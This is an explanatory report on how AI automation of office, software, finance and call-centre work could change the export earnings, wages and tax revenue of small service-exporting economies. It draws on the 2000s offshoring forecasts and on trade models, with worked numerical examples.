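# How AI automation of cognitive services could affect small service-exporting economies

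## How service exports work and why a small economy might be hit hard

A services export is a service that someone in one country sells to a buyer in another. Tourism and shipping are long-established examples. Cheap communications have since let firms sell office work across borders too, and some small countries now earn much of their foreign income from finance, software, customer support and professional work. AI systems can do a growing part of that work, and economists disagree about whether this will lower or raise the exporting countries' income. The worry for small countries is a concentrated shock, a loss that falls mainly on one sector, place or group and is large relative to the whole economy.

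### From the client's payment to the country's income

In finance, a company in Luxembourg might calculate the daily value of a share in an investment fund for a fund manager in New York. In software, a firm in Montevideo might write and maintain an American retailer's payment system. In customer support, workers in Kingston might answer calls from a Canadian telephone company's subscribers.

Suppose the telephone company pays the call centre $100. Perhaps $60 goes to the staff as wages, on which they pay income tax. Another $12 goes to local landlords, electricians and caterers, and $8 becomes local profit and the tax on it. The last $20 leaves the country to pay for imported equipment and foreign software licences. The $80 that stays as wages, profits and taxes is the domestic value added. The payment also arrives in foreign currency, which a small country needs to buy the fuel, food and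 machinery it does not make.

Gross domestic product (GDP) includes the profits of a foreign-owned exporter even when the owner takes them home, so a country with large service exports can report a GDP much larger than the income its residents receive.

AI can reduce the share of export revenue that stays in the country. *Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models a country whose firms replace some local work with AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step work with little human direction) bought from abroad. Money that used to go to local wages then pays for imports. If the call centre above starts paying $20 of every $100 it earns to a foreign AI supplier, and its wage bill falls by that amount, the country keeps $60 instead of $80. The centre then has to sell a third more to keep the country's income the same.

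### How large the trade is

Digitally deliverable services are those a supplier can provide to a foreign client over a network. UNCTAD, the UN trade and development body, estimates on its *International trade* data pages that 2025 exports of these services were almost $4.2 trillion from developed economies and $1.3 trillion from developing ones. These figures are an upper limit on what suppliers delivered over networks, since they may have delivered some of the services in person. The World Trade Organization tries to count only services delivered over networks. Its *Global Trade Outlook and Statistics* (2026) puts these exports at $5.26 trillion, up 10% in a year and equal to 15.2% of world exports of goods and services.

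Business services such as accounting, consulting and research make up the largest share of digitally deliverable exports. "Other business services" account for 41.9%, telecommunications, computer and information services for 25.3%, and finance for 15.2%, according to Chinese commerce ministry figures reported by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经 in *全球服务贸易将达20万亿美元，可数字化交付服务增长强劲* (2026).

Digital services exports have grown steadily, by an average of 7.1% a year over the past decade, according to UNCTAD's *Digital services exports are growing fast*. They now make up 56% of all services exports, but only 16% in the least developed countries. In the second quarter of 2026, services other than transport and travel, most of them digitally tradable, were still up just over 10% on a year earlier, according to the October update of UNCTAD's *International trade* pages. The WTO cut its 2026 forecast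 for growth in all services trade from 4.8% to 3.3%, but it attributed the cut to disruption of transport and travel by war in the Middle East.

The world total shows no collapse, but an industry could disappear from a small exporter without visibly changing that total. According to the WTO, the thirty largest exporters of digitally delivered services account for 91% of the trade, which leaves only 9% for all other countries. Some small economies are among the largest exporters, with Ireland, Singapore and Luxembourg all in the top ten.

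### Why a small country specialises in the first place

A small open economy trades freely with the rest of the world but is too small to affect world prices, so its exporters take the going rate. Its exports depend on comparative advantage, which is its ability to produce something while giving up less other output than its trading partners would.

Suppose a worker in a large country can produce either 20 machine parts or 40 processed insurance claims in a day, while a worker in a small country can produce either 4 parts or 20 claims. The large country is better at both, but it gives up half a part for each claim it processes, and the small country gives up only a fifth of a part. If they trade at 0.3 parts per claim, a worker in the small country can process 20 claims in a day and trade them for 6 parts instead of making 4. The large country gets those 20 claims for 6 parts instead of giving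 up 10 to process them itself.

This is why firms offshore work, or move it to another country, whether to their own subsidiary or to an outside supplier. Much offshoring is business process outsourcing (BPO), which means contracting out routine work such as customer support, payroll or claims handling, often to suppliers abroad.

Now suppose AI multiplies the large country's claims output by five, to 200 a day. The country gives up only a tenth of a part to process a claim itself, so it has no reason to pay 0.3. The small country's workers go back to making 4 parts a day, and their income falls by a third. If they also become five times as productive at processing claims, they give up only 0.04 parts per claim and keep their comparative advantage. At a price of 0.07 parts, a worker who sells 100 claims a day earns 7 parts, more than before. But buyers must want five times as many claims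 for every worker to do this. If demand doesn't grow, four in five workers have to find something else to do.

### How AI could reduce the earnings

In the simplest case, a client stops buying the service. If a telephone company uses an AI agent to answer calls, its payments to a foreign call centre end or go to an AI supplier in a third country. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that this would remove the basis of the trade, because poorer countries won the work through low wages and a system able to do a remote worker's whole job would undercut even those wages.

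The measured evidence is narrow. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) summarises a study by Demirci and colleagues, which found that job posts for automation-prone writing and coding on a leading freelancing platform fell by 21% relative to manual-intensive work within eight months of ChatGPT's release. One-off freelance jobs are among the easiest purchases to cancel, so outsourcing contracts that run for years will probably respond more slowly. *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies* (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, does report early negative effects in call centres and outsourcing, but it adds that firms often wait for clear productivity gains before they reorganise work.

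A supplier can also keep all its clients but earn less from each. Clients who know that AI has halved the time a job takes will ask for a lower rate, and competitors with the same tools will offer one. This worsens the country's terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to its imports. If an hour of support sells for 20% less while import prices stay the same, the country must sell 25% more hours to buy the same imports. In Levy Yeyati's model, a lower export price can push wages down to the lowest level people will accept for paid work, after which paid hours shrink.

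The work may also move to another country whose firms use AI better, possibly the client's own. Gambacorta and colleagues link the gains from AI to preparedness, meaning digital infrastructure, skills and institutions. They cite a simulation in which AI adds 0.5% a year to productivity for a decade. If the gaps in preparedness persist, output in advanced economies rises by more than 2 percentage points relative to emerging ones. If the gaps with the United States halve, the difference is less than 1 point. The simulation covers whole economies, so it is weak evidence about any one export industry. A small country is also not necessarily badly prepared. Singapore, for example, scores highly on digital infrastructure.

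Tax revenue can fall even where sales hold up. An exporter that does the same work with half the staff pays half the wages, and the government loses the income tax and social contributions on the lost wages. If the saving goes to a foreign AI supplier, it does not become taxable local profit either. Displaced workers may also claim public support. A country that collects much of its profit tax from a few multinationals could lose some of that revenue too, because they can book their profits elsewhere for reasons that have little to do with how many people they employ locally.

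### How AI could raise them

The same tools make an exporter's own production cheaper. Gambacorta and colleagues review studies in which generative AI raised productivity by 10–65% on particular tasks. Junior software developers gained 21–67% and senior ones 7–26%. In customer support, Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured an average gain of 15%, with the largest gains among less experienced workers. For a call centre, handling 15% more calls with the same staff cuts the labour cost per call by about 13%.

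When cheaper production lowers prices, revenue grows only if clients buy enough more to make up the difference. A 13% price cut requires about 15% more calls to keep revenue unchanged. The WTO expects such growth for the world as a whole. In its simulations, as 第一财经 reports, AI raises global trade by 40% by 2040, with the largest gains in digitally deliverable services. An experimental WTO estimate puts the European Union's exports of AI-enabled services at over $525 billion in 2024, up from $230 billion in 2022. The increase reflects how fast firms took up AI, but it is not evidence that AI brought in the extra sales, because many of those firms would have exported anyway.

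AI may also lower barriers of skill and language. A programmer who writes hesitant English can send a client fluent messages, and a newcomer can get help with an unfamiliar codebase while colleagues abroad are asleep. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) explains why this could favour offshore workers. They cost much less than engineers in the client's country, and this wage gap matters more when AI tools reduce their disadvantages in productivity and coordination.

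There are two reasons for caution. First, lower barriers help every potential supplier, so an established exporter may face new competitors and lower prices. Second, the large gains for beginners come from narrowly defined tasks. Gambacorta and colleagues point out that junior jobs as a whole may contain more routine work that AI can take over. UNCTAD warns that many developing countries have entered the world market through these routine tasks.

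### The first-round loss

A simple product gives a first idea of how much is at stake for a country:

**First-round loss as a share of GDP = (services exports ÷ GDP) × (share kept at home) × (share of sales lost)**

If a country's services exports equal 10% of GDP, it keeps 80% of the earnings, and it loses a quarter of those sales, the loss is 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.02, or 2% of GDP. For a $20 billion economy, that is $400 million a year. World GDP grew by 2.9% in 2025. A country growing at that pace would lose about two thirds of a year's growth if the whole loss came at once. Spread over ten years, the loss would barely show in the headline figures.

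The share of export earnings kept at home matters as much as the size of the exports. If a financial centre has exports worth 40% of GDP but keeps only a fifth of the earnings, losing a quarter of its export sales would also reduce its GDP by 2%.

The calculation leaves out later effects on income. Call-centre workers who lose their wages spend less in local shops, and the shops then cut back too. If each dollar of lost income reduces other local income by 50 cents, the 2% loss becomes 3%. However, some of the workers will find other jobs, and their new earnings will reduce the loss.

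It also assumes that the country loses sales because it does less work. If prices fall instead, the country still spends the same amount on imported software and equipment. In the example, a 25% price cut on the same volume of work lowers domestic income by 2.5% of GDP, not 2%. A country can also lose income without losing any sales. If payments to foreign AI suppliers cut the share kept at home from 80% to 60%, domestic income again falls by 2% of GDP, but export statistics would not change.

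### Why size matters

Large countries sell services abroad too, but most of their workers serve customers at home, and a displaced accountant there has more industries to try than one in a small country. Under Development, a newsletter on growth in low- and middle-income countries, reviews the alternatives to service exports and finds none of them an adequate replacement. A very large data centre employs only 100 to 200 people. Data labelling pays little and moves quickly to wherever workers accept less pay. On some projects in the Philippines, the rate fell from $10 a task to under one cent. Farming tends to shed workers as it becomes more productive. Sending workers abroad earns a great deal in remittances, but it depends on the immigration politics of richer countries.

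Part of this argument is weaker for very small countries. Under Development looks for an industry that could employ tens of millions of people, but a country of half a million may need only one new industry. The paper also notes that the economies tourism has made rich are mostly microstates such as the Seychelles and the Bahamas. However, estimates for small islands suggest that more than half of each tourist dollar goes abroad to foreign hotels, airlines and food suppliers. If 80 cents of each dollar of call-centre exports stayed in the country, replacing that income would therefore take more than $1.60 of tourism.

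Small exporters also have little control over prices. A large producer can sometimes hold back supply to keep the price up, but if a small country's call centres refuse to match a lower rate, the client goes elsewhere. But a small country that becomes more efficient can also double its sales without pushing down the market price.

Dependence on a few buyers adds to the risk. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* finds that developing countries rely heavily on a few major economies as export destinations. A small industry can depend on just a few firms within those economies. If five clients of equal size buy everything a country's call centres produce, losing one cuts sales by a fifth. A large country with hundreds of clients is less exposed, because some will be expanding while others cut back.

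According to the same World Bank report, employment in developing countries has risen in the sectors most exposed to AI, which is evidence against expecting the worst. But this finding covers developing countries in general, where most service workers have customers at home. In South Asia, the World Bank finds that generative AI is reshaping jobs especially at globally connected firms, which sell to clients abroad.

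## The offshoring forecasts of the 2000s and what followed

In the mid-2000s, economists tried to forecast how cheap telecommunications would affect tradable office work, amid worries that jobs in rich countries might move to places like India. Those forecasts are now old enough to check, and many estimates of AI's effect on jobs also start by scoring occupations in a similar way.

### A line between personal and impersonal services

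In February 2004 Gregory Mankiw, then chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, called offshoring an ordinary kind of trade and a good thing. Politicians of both parties attacked him. In *Offshoring* (2006), the Princeton economist Alan Blinder agreed with Mankiw about trade in general but thought he had badly underestimated what was coming.

Economists had traditionally counted a product as tradable if someone could put it in a box and ship it. Blinder argued that data networks had made many services tradable too. He expected the important distinction to be between personal services, which need physical presence or lose much of their quality without it, and impersonal services, which suppliers can deliver electronically with little or no loss. This distinction does not follow education levels. Taxi drivers and airline pilots both provide personal services, while typists and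 securities analysts both provide impersonal ones, so more schooling would not in itself protect workers from offshoring.

Fewer than a million US service jobs had moved abroad when Blinder wrote, less than two weeks' worth of normal job losses. The United States had about 14 million manufacturing jobs, and he guessed that two to three times as many service jobs would eventually face foreign competition. He thought a forecast by the consultancy Forrester Research, that 3.3 million service jobs would move by 2015, was too low. He did not expect mass unemployment, since farming's share of American workers had fallen from 84% in 1810 to under 2% and workers had moved into other jobs. He expected displaced workers, many of them well educated, to put open trade under strain.

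### Scoring the occupations

Blinder (2009), in *How Many US Jobs Might be Offshorable?*, replaced the earlier guess with scores for 817 occupations, using O*NET, a US database that describes the tasks in each one. He and a research assistant first asked whether the worker had to be at a particular place in the United States. Jobs that required this, such as dentistry and farming, could not move. For the rest, they asked whether workers had to be near their team or plant. Jobs that did not require this, such as programming, counted as highly offshorable. Jobs that did require it counted as offshorable if the whole unit could move, as a factory can, and as hard to offshore if the unit had to stay in the country. They then set each score by judgement, giving lower scores to jobs that involved face-to-face contact.

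| Category | Score | US jobs in 2004 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly offshorable | 76–100 | 8.2 million | Programmers, data entry keyers, actuaries |
| Offshorable | 51–75 | 20.7 million | Factory workers, accountants, credit analysts |
| Hard to offshore | 26–50 | 8.8 million | Shipping clerks, radio announcers |
| Non-offshorable | 0–25 | 92.6 million | Nurses, taxi drivers, child care workers |

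The top two categories make up 22.2% of jobs. Adding the upper part of the third raises the share to 25.6%, and adding all of it raises the share to 29.0%, or 37.8 million jobs. Blinder meant that these jobs could move within a decade or two, and he expected only a fraction to do so. Readers often missed that distinction. The think tank ITIF attacked his earlier essay in *Apocalypse Soon?* (2006), taking him to be predicting that one in three American jobs would probably go overseas.

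Blinder used his own judgement to score how easily each occupation could be offshored. He also tried a mechanical index built from five O*NET ratings, but its ranking had a correlation of only 0.16 with his own. The index placed telemarketers among the hardest workers to offshore, and he took this as a reason to prefer human judgement. A human resources professional who scored the occupations separately agreed with him on whether a job could move at all in 587 of 799 cases (73%). When 901 Harvard business students repeated the exercise, their scores had a correlation of 0.60 with his, but their estimates of the share of jobs that could be offshored ranged from 21% to 42%.

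One score for a whole occupation also hides differences between its jobs. For example, only some secretaries could work from anywhere. Blinder had split secretaries and a few other large occupations into parts with different scores, but the split was largely guesswork. To measure the differences directly, *Alternative Measures of Offshorability* (Blinder and Krueger 2009, published in a journal in 2013) surveyed 2,513 American workers about their own jobs. When workers judged for themselves whether they could do their jobs remotely, 25.3% of jobs were classified as offshorable. Inferring the answer from questions about personal contact and loss of quality gave 27.5%, and professional coders who read the job descriptions put the share at about 23%. Any two of these measures agreed on 70–79% of workers, so the overall estimate of about a quarter is more reliable than the classification of any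 particular job. The survey's response rate was only 17.9%.

### What happened to the jobs

Adam Ozimek's *Overboard on Offshore Fears* (2019) matched Blinder's offshorability scores to census data on 414 occupations and found no relation between a job's score and its growth over the following decade. Of 26 highly offshorable occupations, 15 grew and 11 shrank, and together they shed fewer than 200,000 jobs in ten years, according to a New York Times passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019). Forrester had forecast losses of about 300,000 service jobs a year.

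The share of Americans working at home rose from 3.3% in 2000 to 5.2% in 2017, and it rose most in the occupations that Blinder had scored as most offshorable. Blinder had identified work that people could do remotely, and employers mostly let Americans do it from home instead of moving it abroad.

Ozimek wrote the report for Upwork, a freelancing platform that profits from remote work, though anyone can repeat his main test with public data. A bigger limitation is that job growth does not measure offshoring. An American software firm can send half its new work to Bangalore and still hire at home if demand grows quickly enough. The test therefore shows that offshoring did not visibly shrink these occupations relative to others, but not how much work moved. It also covers only about half of the longer period Blinder had in mind.

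Some of the work did move. India built a large software export industry from the early 2000s, helped by English-speaking engineers, strong technical universities and low labour costs. *Telemigration and Development*, by the trade economists Baldwin and Dingel, reports that India's exports of "other business services", such as accounting and consulting, grew by 12% a year from 2005 to 2019, reaching $51 billion. Blinder had told Americans to worry about India in services and China in manufacturing. He was right about India, but China's exports of these services grew just as fast and reached $68 billion.

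Baldwin had also objected at the time, in VoxEU's *How many jobs are onshorable*, that trade in services runs both ways. Developed countries still account for about 75% of the world's services exports, and they export more services than they import.

The most important point for small exporters is that the forecasting error concerned job losses in the client countries. A loss of 200,000 jobs is about one US job in 700, but it would be one job in ten in a supplier country with two million workers. The small effect on client countries is therefore poor evidence that a small supplier would be little affected by losing the work.

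### Why so much of the work stayed

Baldwin and Dingel use "telemigration" to mean remote work done from another country. They point out that a job's suitability for remote work depends only on the job, while its suitability for telemigration also depends on the people abroad who might do it. Those people need the right skills and must be good substitutes for the client's existing workers. This is difficult because jobs that people can do remotely rely more than others on command of English, persuasion and reading social cues.

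The difficulty of working across borders shows up in trade data. Baldwin and Dingel find that among the G20 economies, after adjusting for market size and distance, a shared language is associated with roughly 50% more trade in "other business services", and a shared legal tradition with about 20% more. Distance also reduces this trade, and its effect barely weakened between 2005 and 2019, even though calls and file transfers had become almost free. In Upwork's records, American clients hire more freelancers from the United States than from any other country, even though the platform holds payments in escrow and publishes freelancers' ratings, which ought to make strangers abroad easier to trust.

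Baldwin and Dingel ask what would happen if technology cut the effective distance between India and the United States by a quarter. They estimate that India's exports of these services to the United States would rise by about 18%. To estimate the number of jobs, they divide the $11.1 billion that Americans spent on these services from India in 2019 by an Indian wage of $2.34 an hour and a 2,000-hour year, which gives 2.4 million. An 18% increase would add about 420,000 jobs, less than a tenth of one percent of India's workforce of around half a billion. This crude conversion treats all the spending as wages, so a better one would probably give a smaller number.

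The method assumes that a given fall in trade costs always raises trade by the same proportion, which rules out sudden change. Baldwin and Dingel also build a model without that restriction, in which a small fall in costs can shift a large amount of service work to low-wage countries if many tasks are close to the point where a foreign supplier becomes cheaper. The trade figures up to 2019 can be explained without this second model, but it matters for AI because tasks clustered near the same threshold could also leave those countries together.

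### Selling services instead of manufactures

Governments in poorer countries took India's success as a sign that service exports could be a route out of poverty. The older route was manufacturing. AI Frontiers gives South Korea as the model case, with textiles in the 1960s, heavy industry in the 1970s and electronics in the 1980s. That route has narrowed because opportunities to industrialise now run out earlier, and at lower incomes, than they did for previous countries, a pattern economists call premature deindustrialisation.

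Exporting services looked like a way for countries to develop without relying on manufacturing. They would need educated workers, good internet connections and English more than ports and steel mills, and remote work for foreign firms pays two to four times what manufacturing does. Workers who leave an exporting firm also take its methods to other local firms. Rwanda launched a plan in 2013 to become the Singapore of Africa, and Kenya is seeking a million outsourcing jobs in five years. *Globotics and Development* (Baldwin and Forslid, 2023) presents the extreme case as a thought experiment, in which manufacturing employs no one and services are freely tradable.

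The Harvard economist Dani Rodrik doubts that services can do what factories did, which was to hire people straight from the farm and make them much more productive. Service industries that sell well abroad, such as software and finance, mostly hire people who are already educated. Shops, restaurants and other services that employ large numbers of less educated workers sell to local customers, whose incomes limit how far these businesses can grow. An export industry can therefore thrive without changing most people's work.

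Baldwin and Dingel's figure of 420,000 jobs fits this view well for India. The view is less convincing for a very small country, which may need only one such industry. But the more completely the strategy succeeds in such a country, the more the country would lose if clients stopped buying.

### What carries over to AI

Most AI exposure scores use roughly the same method as Blinder. A researcher lists the tasks in an occupation, judges which ones the technology could do and counts the workers affected. Blinder's figure of a quarter of US jobs was a reasonable estimate of what could technically be offshored, and the spread of home working supports it. It was a poor guide to what firms would do, because explaining work to a distant supplier, checking the results, trusting outsiders with customers' data and satisfying regulators all cost money. The trade theorists Gene Grossman and Esteban Rossi-Hansberg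 account for this by giving each task its own offshoring cost.

A firm that hands work to an AI agent pays similar costs. So far, the American data on AI closely resemble Ozimek's. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, finds that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed.

Exported work does not warrant the same discount, because firms have already done much of the preparation that automating it would require. The client has written down the procedure, agreed how to measure quality and cleared the data to be shared outside the firm, so replacing the supplier with an AI agent takes less further work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) finds that AI brings its most consistent gains on structured tasks, and a task that a contract can specify is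 usually structured. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* raises the possibility that offshore software tasks are easier to codify and so to automate. Its estimates show no shift towards offshore hiring after firms adopted the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, but they are too imprecise to settle whether offshore workers did better or worse than domestic ones.

The occupations that can be offshored also overlap with those exposed to AI. PRB, a US population research organisation, lists the ten most offshorable occupations on Blinder's ranking, including programmers, data entry keyers, drafters, actuaries, statisticians and film editors. They produce code, text, numbers and images, as does generative AI. Both offshoring and AI can extend beyond routine work. Blinder and Krueger found routine jobs no more offshorable than others, and the AI exposure index in *Towards the Terminator Economy*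 (2024) is negatively correlated with an older measure of computerisation centred on routine tasks.

The same index has a positive but fairly weak correlation with a standard measure of offshorability, so the overlap is partial. One reason may be that some offshorable jobs, such as those of the welders, machinists and assemblers on Blinder's own list, involve work a language model cannot do. A country that exports only office services has none of these jobs in its export industry, so the overlap there is probably greater than the correlation for the whole US workforce implies.

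Offshoring and AI automation differ in who receives the money. Suppose an American insurer pays a clerk $50,000 a year and then moves the job to a supplier abroad for $12,000. The insurer saves $38,000, and the supplier's country gains $12,000 in export revenue. If an AI agent later does the work for $3,000, the insurer saves another $9,000, the AI company receives $3,000, and the supplier's country loses all $12,000. According to AI Frontiers, most of this value is likely to go to companies in wealthy countries.

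The example is also somewhat reassuring for the supplier, because the insurer would save $47,000 by automating a job that is still in America and $9,000 by automating one it has already moved offshore. Whether firms start with the larger saving or the easier task is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between industries.

Suppliers may see their prices fall before they lose the work. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Naim Bin Hasan interviewed 30 Bangladeshi online freelancers in 2025. Twenty-one used generative AI, and sixteen said it was replacing freelance work, though eleven of those sixteen thought it mainly affected others, such as beginners or people doing basic tasks. Participants described clients who cited AI as a reason to offer less. Thirty interviews cannot show how far pay has fallen, but the direction is the opposite of what Blinder saw in the 2000s, when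 reports of skilled-worker shortages at India's big software firms came with upward pressure on wages.

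## What trade theory predicts when AI can do the exported work

A client choosing between a call-centre worker and an AI agent will compare the price per resolved call. If AI resolves a comparable call for $0.50 and a worker resolves 10 an hour, the client will pay at most $5 for an hour of the worker's time. That limit is the worker's hourly output multiplied by AI's price per unit. The $5 also has to cover the office, the supervisors and the supplier's profit, so the wage must be lower.

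Better human service raises the ceiling. If customers who speak to a person call back less often, and the client values this at $0.20 a call, the ceiling rises to $7. AI that helps the worker also raises it, to $7.50 minus the cost of the tool if the worker handles 15 calls an hour. But the same technical progress usually lowers the price of the AI agent. If that price halves while the worker becomes 50% faster, the ceiling falls to $3.75.

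The quality premium may also shrink. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) used Upwork contract data and found that, after ChatGPT's release, workers' profiles predicted client demand less well and their hourly rates predicted it better in the job categories most exposed to AI. Hasan's *Using the Tool That Replaces You* describes an "adoption bind" for workers, in which each freelancer uses AI to keep up, but the market price falls when competitors and clients do the same. Suppliers on long contracts may keep their premium for longer.

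The price of AI sets a ceiling on what human suppliers can charge for the same work, but this doesn't affect suppliers that already charge less. If AI can do an hour of call-centre work for $5, a call centre charging $4 keeps its clients, while one charging $12 has to offer much better service to keep them. Low-wage exporters therefore have more time before AI undercuts them, though its price can keep falling after their wages can fall no further.

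### Why trade can continue while wages fall

Comparative advantage implies that people will still have something to sell even if AI does every job better. Computing capacity is limited, so its owners use it where it earns most and leave other work to people. But this argument shows only that a country does better by trading than by not trading, and the country could still be worse off than it was before AI.

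Suppose call-centre work pays $8 an hour and the next best job, in a local shop, pays $2. If AI lowers call-centre pay to $5, workers stay, and the country's gain from exporting an hour of their time falls from $6 to $3. If pay drops to $1.50, they move to shop work. The country has followed its comparative advantage throughout, but these workers have lost three quarters of their income. In a small country, the influx of workers may also push shop wages below $2.

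### Trade in tasks

Older trade models had countries exchanging finished goods. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg (2008), in *Trading Tasks*, divided production into many small tasks, each of which a firm can do at home or send abroad. A task takes more labour abroad, because people have to explain the work and check it, and some tasks need much more extra labour than others. Firms offshore the easiest tasks first and stop where the cost is the same in both places:

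**home wage = (labour needed abroad ÷ labour needed at home, for the last task sent) × foreign wage**

Suppose the home wage is $20 an hour and the foreign wage is $5. The task easiest to offshore takes twice as much labour abroad, the hardest takes six times as much, and the rest are spread evenly between. The firm offshores every task that takes less than four times as much labour abroad, which is half of them. Work that takes an hour at home then costs an average of $17.50 instead of $20, of which the foreign supplier receives $7.50.

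A trade model can treat AI as another place to send tasks. If AI takes over the easiest 30% of them, the supplier's revenue falls from $7.50 to $3.60. But AI may also make offshoring easier by lowering skill and language barriers. If it cuts the labour needed abroad by a fifth, the firm also offshores much harder tasks, and the supplier's revenue recovers to $7.38. These numbers are invented, and slightly different ones would make the supplier a clear winner or loser, but they show that an exporter can keep its revenue while most of its work changes.

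Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg were mainly interested in wages in the country that sends tasks away. They separate the change in the wage into three effects:

- **Productivity effect:** Firms save money on the tasks they offshore, which works like an increase in the productivity of their remaining workers and raises demand for them.
- **Relative-price effect:** Cheaper production lowers the price of the products that use this kind of labour most, which usually lowers its wage.
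- **Labour-supply effect:** Workers whose tasks have gone abroad need other work, which can push wages down.

A call centre that passes simple calls to a foreign AI agent is itself offshoring work, so its workers face the productivity, relative-price and labour-supply effects. The productivity effect is close to zero for the first tasks offshored and grows as more follow, so the gain to wages may come late. The relative-price effect disappears if a small economy is the only one to get the new technology, because it cannot move world prices. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg call that case artificial, since large countries usually get the technology too. AI is available to every competing call centre, so the price per call is likely to fall.

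The labour-supply effect depends on what else the country produces. In a standard two-industry economy, the industry that uses more of the displaced labour expands and absorbs it without a fall in wages. An economy that makes only one product has no other industry to absorb the labour, so wages have to adjust. A very small service exporter is closer to the one-product economy than India is.

### Falling terms of trade

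An exporter can become poorer while the world becomes richer. In a model by Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, a poor country owns only labour. It sells labour-intensive inputs to rich countries, which combine them with capital. World output is

**Y = K^α × L^(1−α)**

where K is capital, L is labour and α is the share of income that goes to capital. Automation raises α. With two units of capital per worker and α at 0.4, output per worker is 1.32 and the wage is 0.79. If α rises to 0.5, output per worker rises to 1.41 but the wage falls to 0.71. The world is 7% richer and the labour exporter is 11% poorer, because the wage is also its export price.

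The result reverses when labour is scarce enough. With ten units of capital per worker, the same change raises the wage by 5%, because saving scarce labour increases output so much. Countries that own capital also share in its gains. In the first example, a small rise in α harms only countries with less than about 0.9 units of capital per worker, which is under half the world average.

Those are short-run results. Higher returns on capital encourage investors to build more of it, which raises wages again. If the long-run interest rate does not change and capital and labour are the only inputs, workers end up better off. If production also needs land or another scarce resource, its owners can take the gains, and workers may lose permanently. And if machines can replace workers completely, the return on machines sets the wage and so caps wages across the whole economy.

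Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2022), in *Will the AI revolution cause a great divergence?*, find that poorer countries could fall behind even without a fall in export prices. In their model, "robots" stand for any technology that closely replaces labour. High wages make robots more worthwhile, so rich countries use more of them and gain more when they improve. Investors then move capital to rich countries, which lowers the poorer country's GDP for a time, though its GDP rises in the long run. When the model includes a second industry and robots mainly replace unskilled workers, the price of what the poorer country sells falls, and its GDP can fall permanently.

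Across 43 countries, 10% higher wages are associated with about 17% more industrial robots per factory worker. But in exported services, the client can automate the work even if the supplier has no reason to.

Both models of falling export prices concern less-skilled labour, while many service exporters sell educated labour. Korinek and Stiglitz count skills as a form of capital, so a country of software engineers would probably gain. The same mechanism can harm that country only if AI replaces educated workers instead of making them more valuable.

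### How AI could widen offshoring

Baldwin expects offshoring to grow. According to a summary by IMA India, a business information firm, he thinks language models let anyone with a cheap subscription draw on the skills of highly paid professionals. If a firm still needs a person to supervise the AI, it may as well employ one where wages are lower. When he had freelancers from an advanced and an emerging economy do the same tasks, ChatGPT greatly narrowed a clear gap in the quality of their work.

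Falling language barriers would help some exporters at the expense of others. NUS IREUS's *Levelling the playing field* reports that Cao and Li's study of Upwork over 22 months supports the idea that generative AI narrows the gap between native and non-native English speakers. Baldwin therefore expects India and the Philippines to lose part of the advantage they get from English. An English-speaking Caribbean country would have the same problem, with new competitors in Latin America, Africa and China.

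The direction of the effect may also depend on how capable AI is. IESE Business School's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?* (2026) summarises a model by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs in which poorer countries do routine office work and richer ones solve the harder problems. AI with about the knowledge of a routine worker adds to the routine workforce in poorer countries, so their best people move up to problem-solving, which those countries might start to export. AI with the knowledge of an expert adds to the supply of problem-solvers in rich countries, where most of the computing power is, and this increases demand for routine work from abroad.

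That second outcome is only partly reassuring, because it seems to require that AI has better uses than routine work. If computing becomes cheap enough, AI can do the routine work too, and the wage ceiling applies. IESE also notes that AI working unsupervised for hours or days may replace the least knowledgeable workers.

In the World Bank working paper *Generative AI*, Liu (2024) finds that small open economies that adopt AI early can gain a comparative advantage in finance, software and professional services, while those that adopt it late can lose the advantage they have. Liu also warns of "premature de-professionalization", the equivalent in these industries of premature deindustrialisation. Low wages are a disadvantage for exporters here because they give local firms less reason to adopt AI.

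### Paying for foreign AI

An exporter that adopts AI has to buy it, usually from abroad. Levy Yeyati models how a small country pays for these imports. The model economy has a tradable sector, local services such as accounting for domestic firms, and personal work such as care, which only people can do. Firms in the first two sectors use a foreign AI agent for a task when that costs less than paying a person.

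Workers displaced by AI move to other jobs, and wages fall until they reach a floor, the lowest pay that people will accept for an hour's work. While wages are above the floor, everyone keeps working, so cheaper AI raises the volume of output. At the floor, further displacement reduces paid hours instead, and the country can end up worse off.

Tradable output, Y_T, has to pay for three things: the tradables that residents buy, the AI agents that tradable firms use and the AI agents that local services use. Let E be residents' total spending, which equals national income when trade balances. They spend a share γ_T of it on tradables and γ_N on local services. Tradable firms pay a share μ_T of their revenue to foreign AI suppliers, and local services pay μ_N. Setting the three uses equal to output and rearranging gives

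**E = (1 − μ_T) × Y_T ÷ (γ_T + γ_N × μ_N)**

Suppose a country produces $4 billion of tradables and spends 40% of its income on tradables and 40% on local services. Without AI, its income is 4 ÷ 0.4 = $10 billion. If tradable firms then pay 10% of their revenue to foreign AI suppliers, local service firms pay 5%, and tradable output does not change, income falls to 3.6 ÷ 0.42 = $8.57 billion. To get back to $10 billion, the country must produce $4.67 billion of tradables, about 17% more. At that income, residents buy the same amount of tradables as before, so foreigners must buy the extra $0.67 billion, which equals the AI bill.

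Whether output grows that much depends on how strongly it responds to lower costs. By Levy Yeyati's figures, the cost of carrying out tasks would have to fall by about 10% in Brazil and about 45% in Mexico for output of tradables to rise by 17%.

The price of AI depends on how the supplier and the buyer divide the saving. Suppose a task costs $1.00 when a person does it and costs the AI supplier $0.10. If the supplier keeps 15% of the $0.90 saving, it charges about $0.24. If it keeps 66%, it charges about $0.69.

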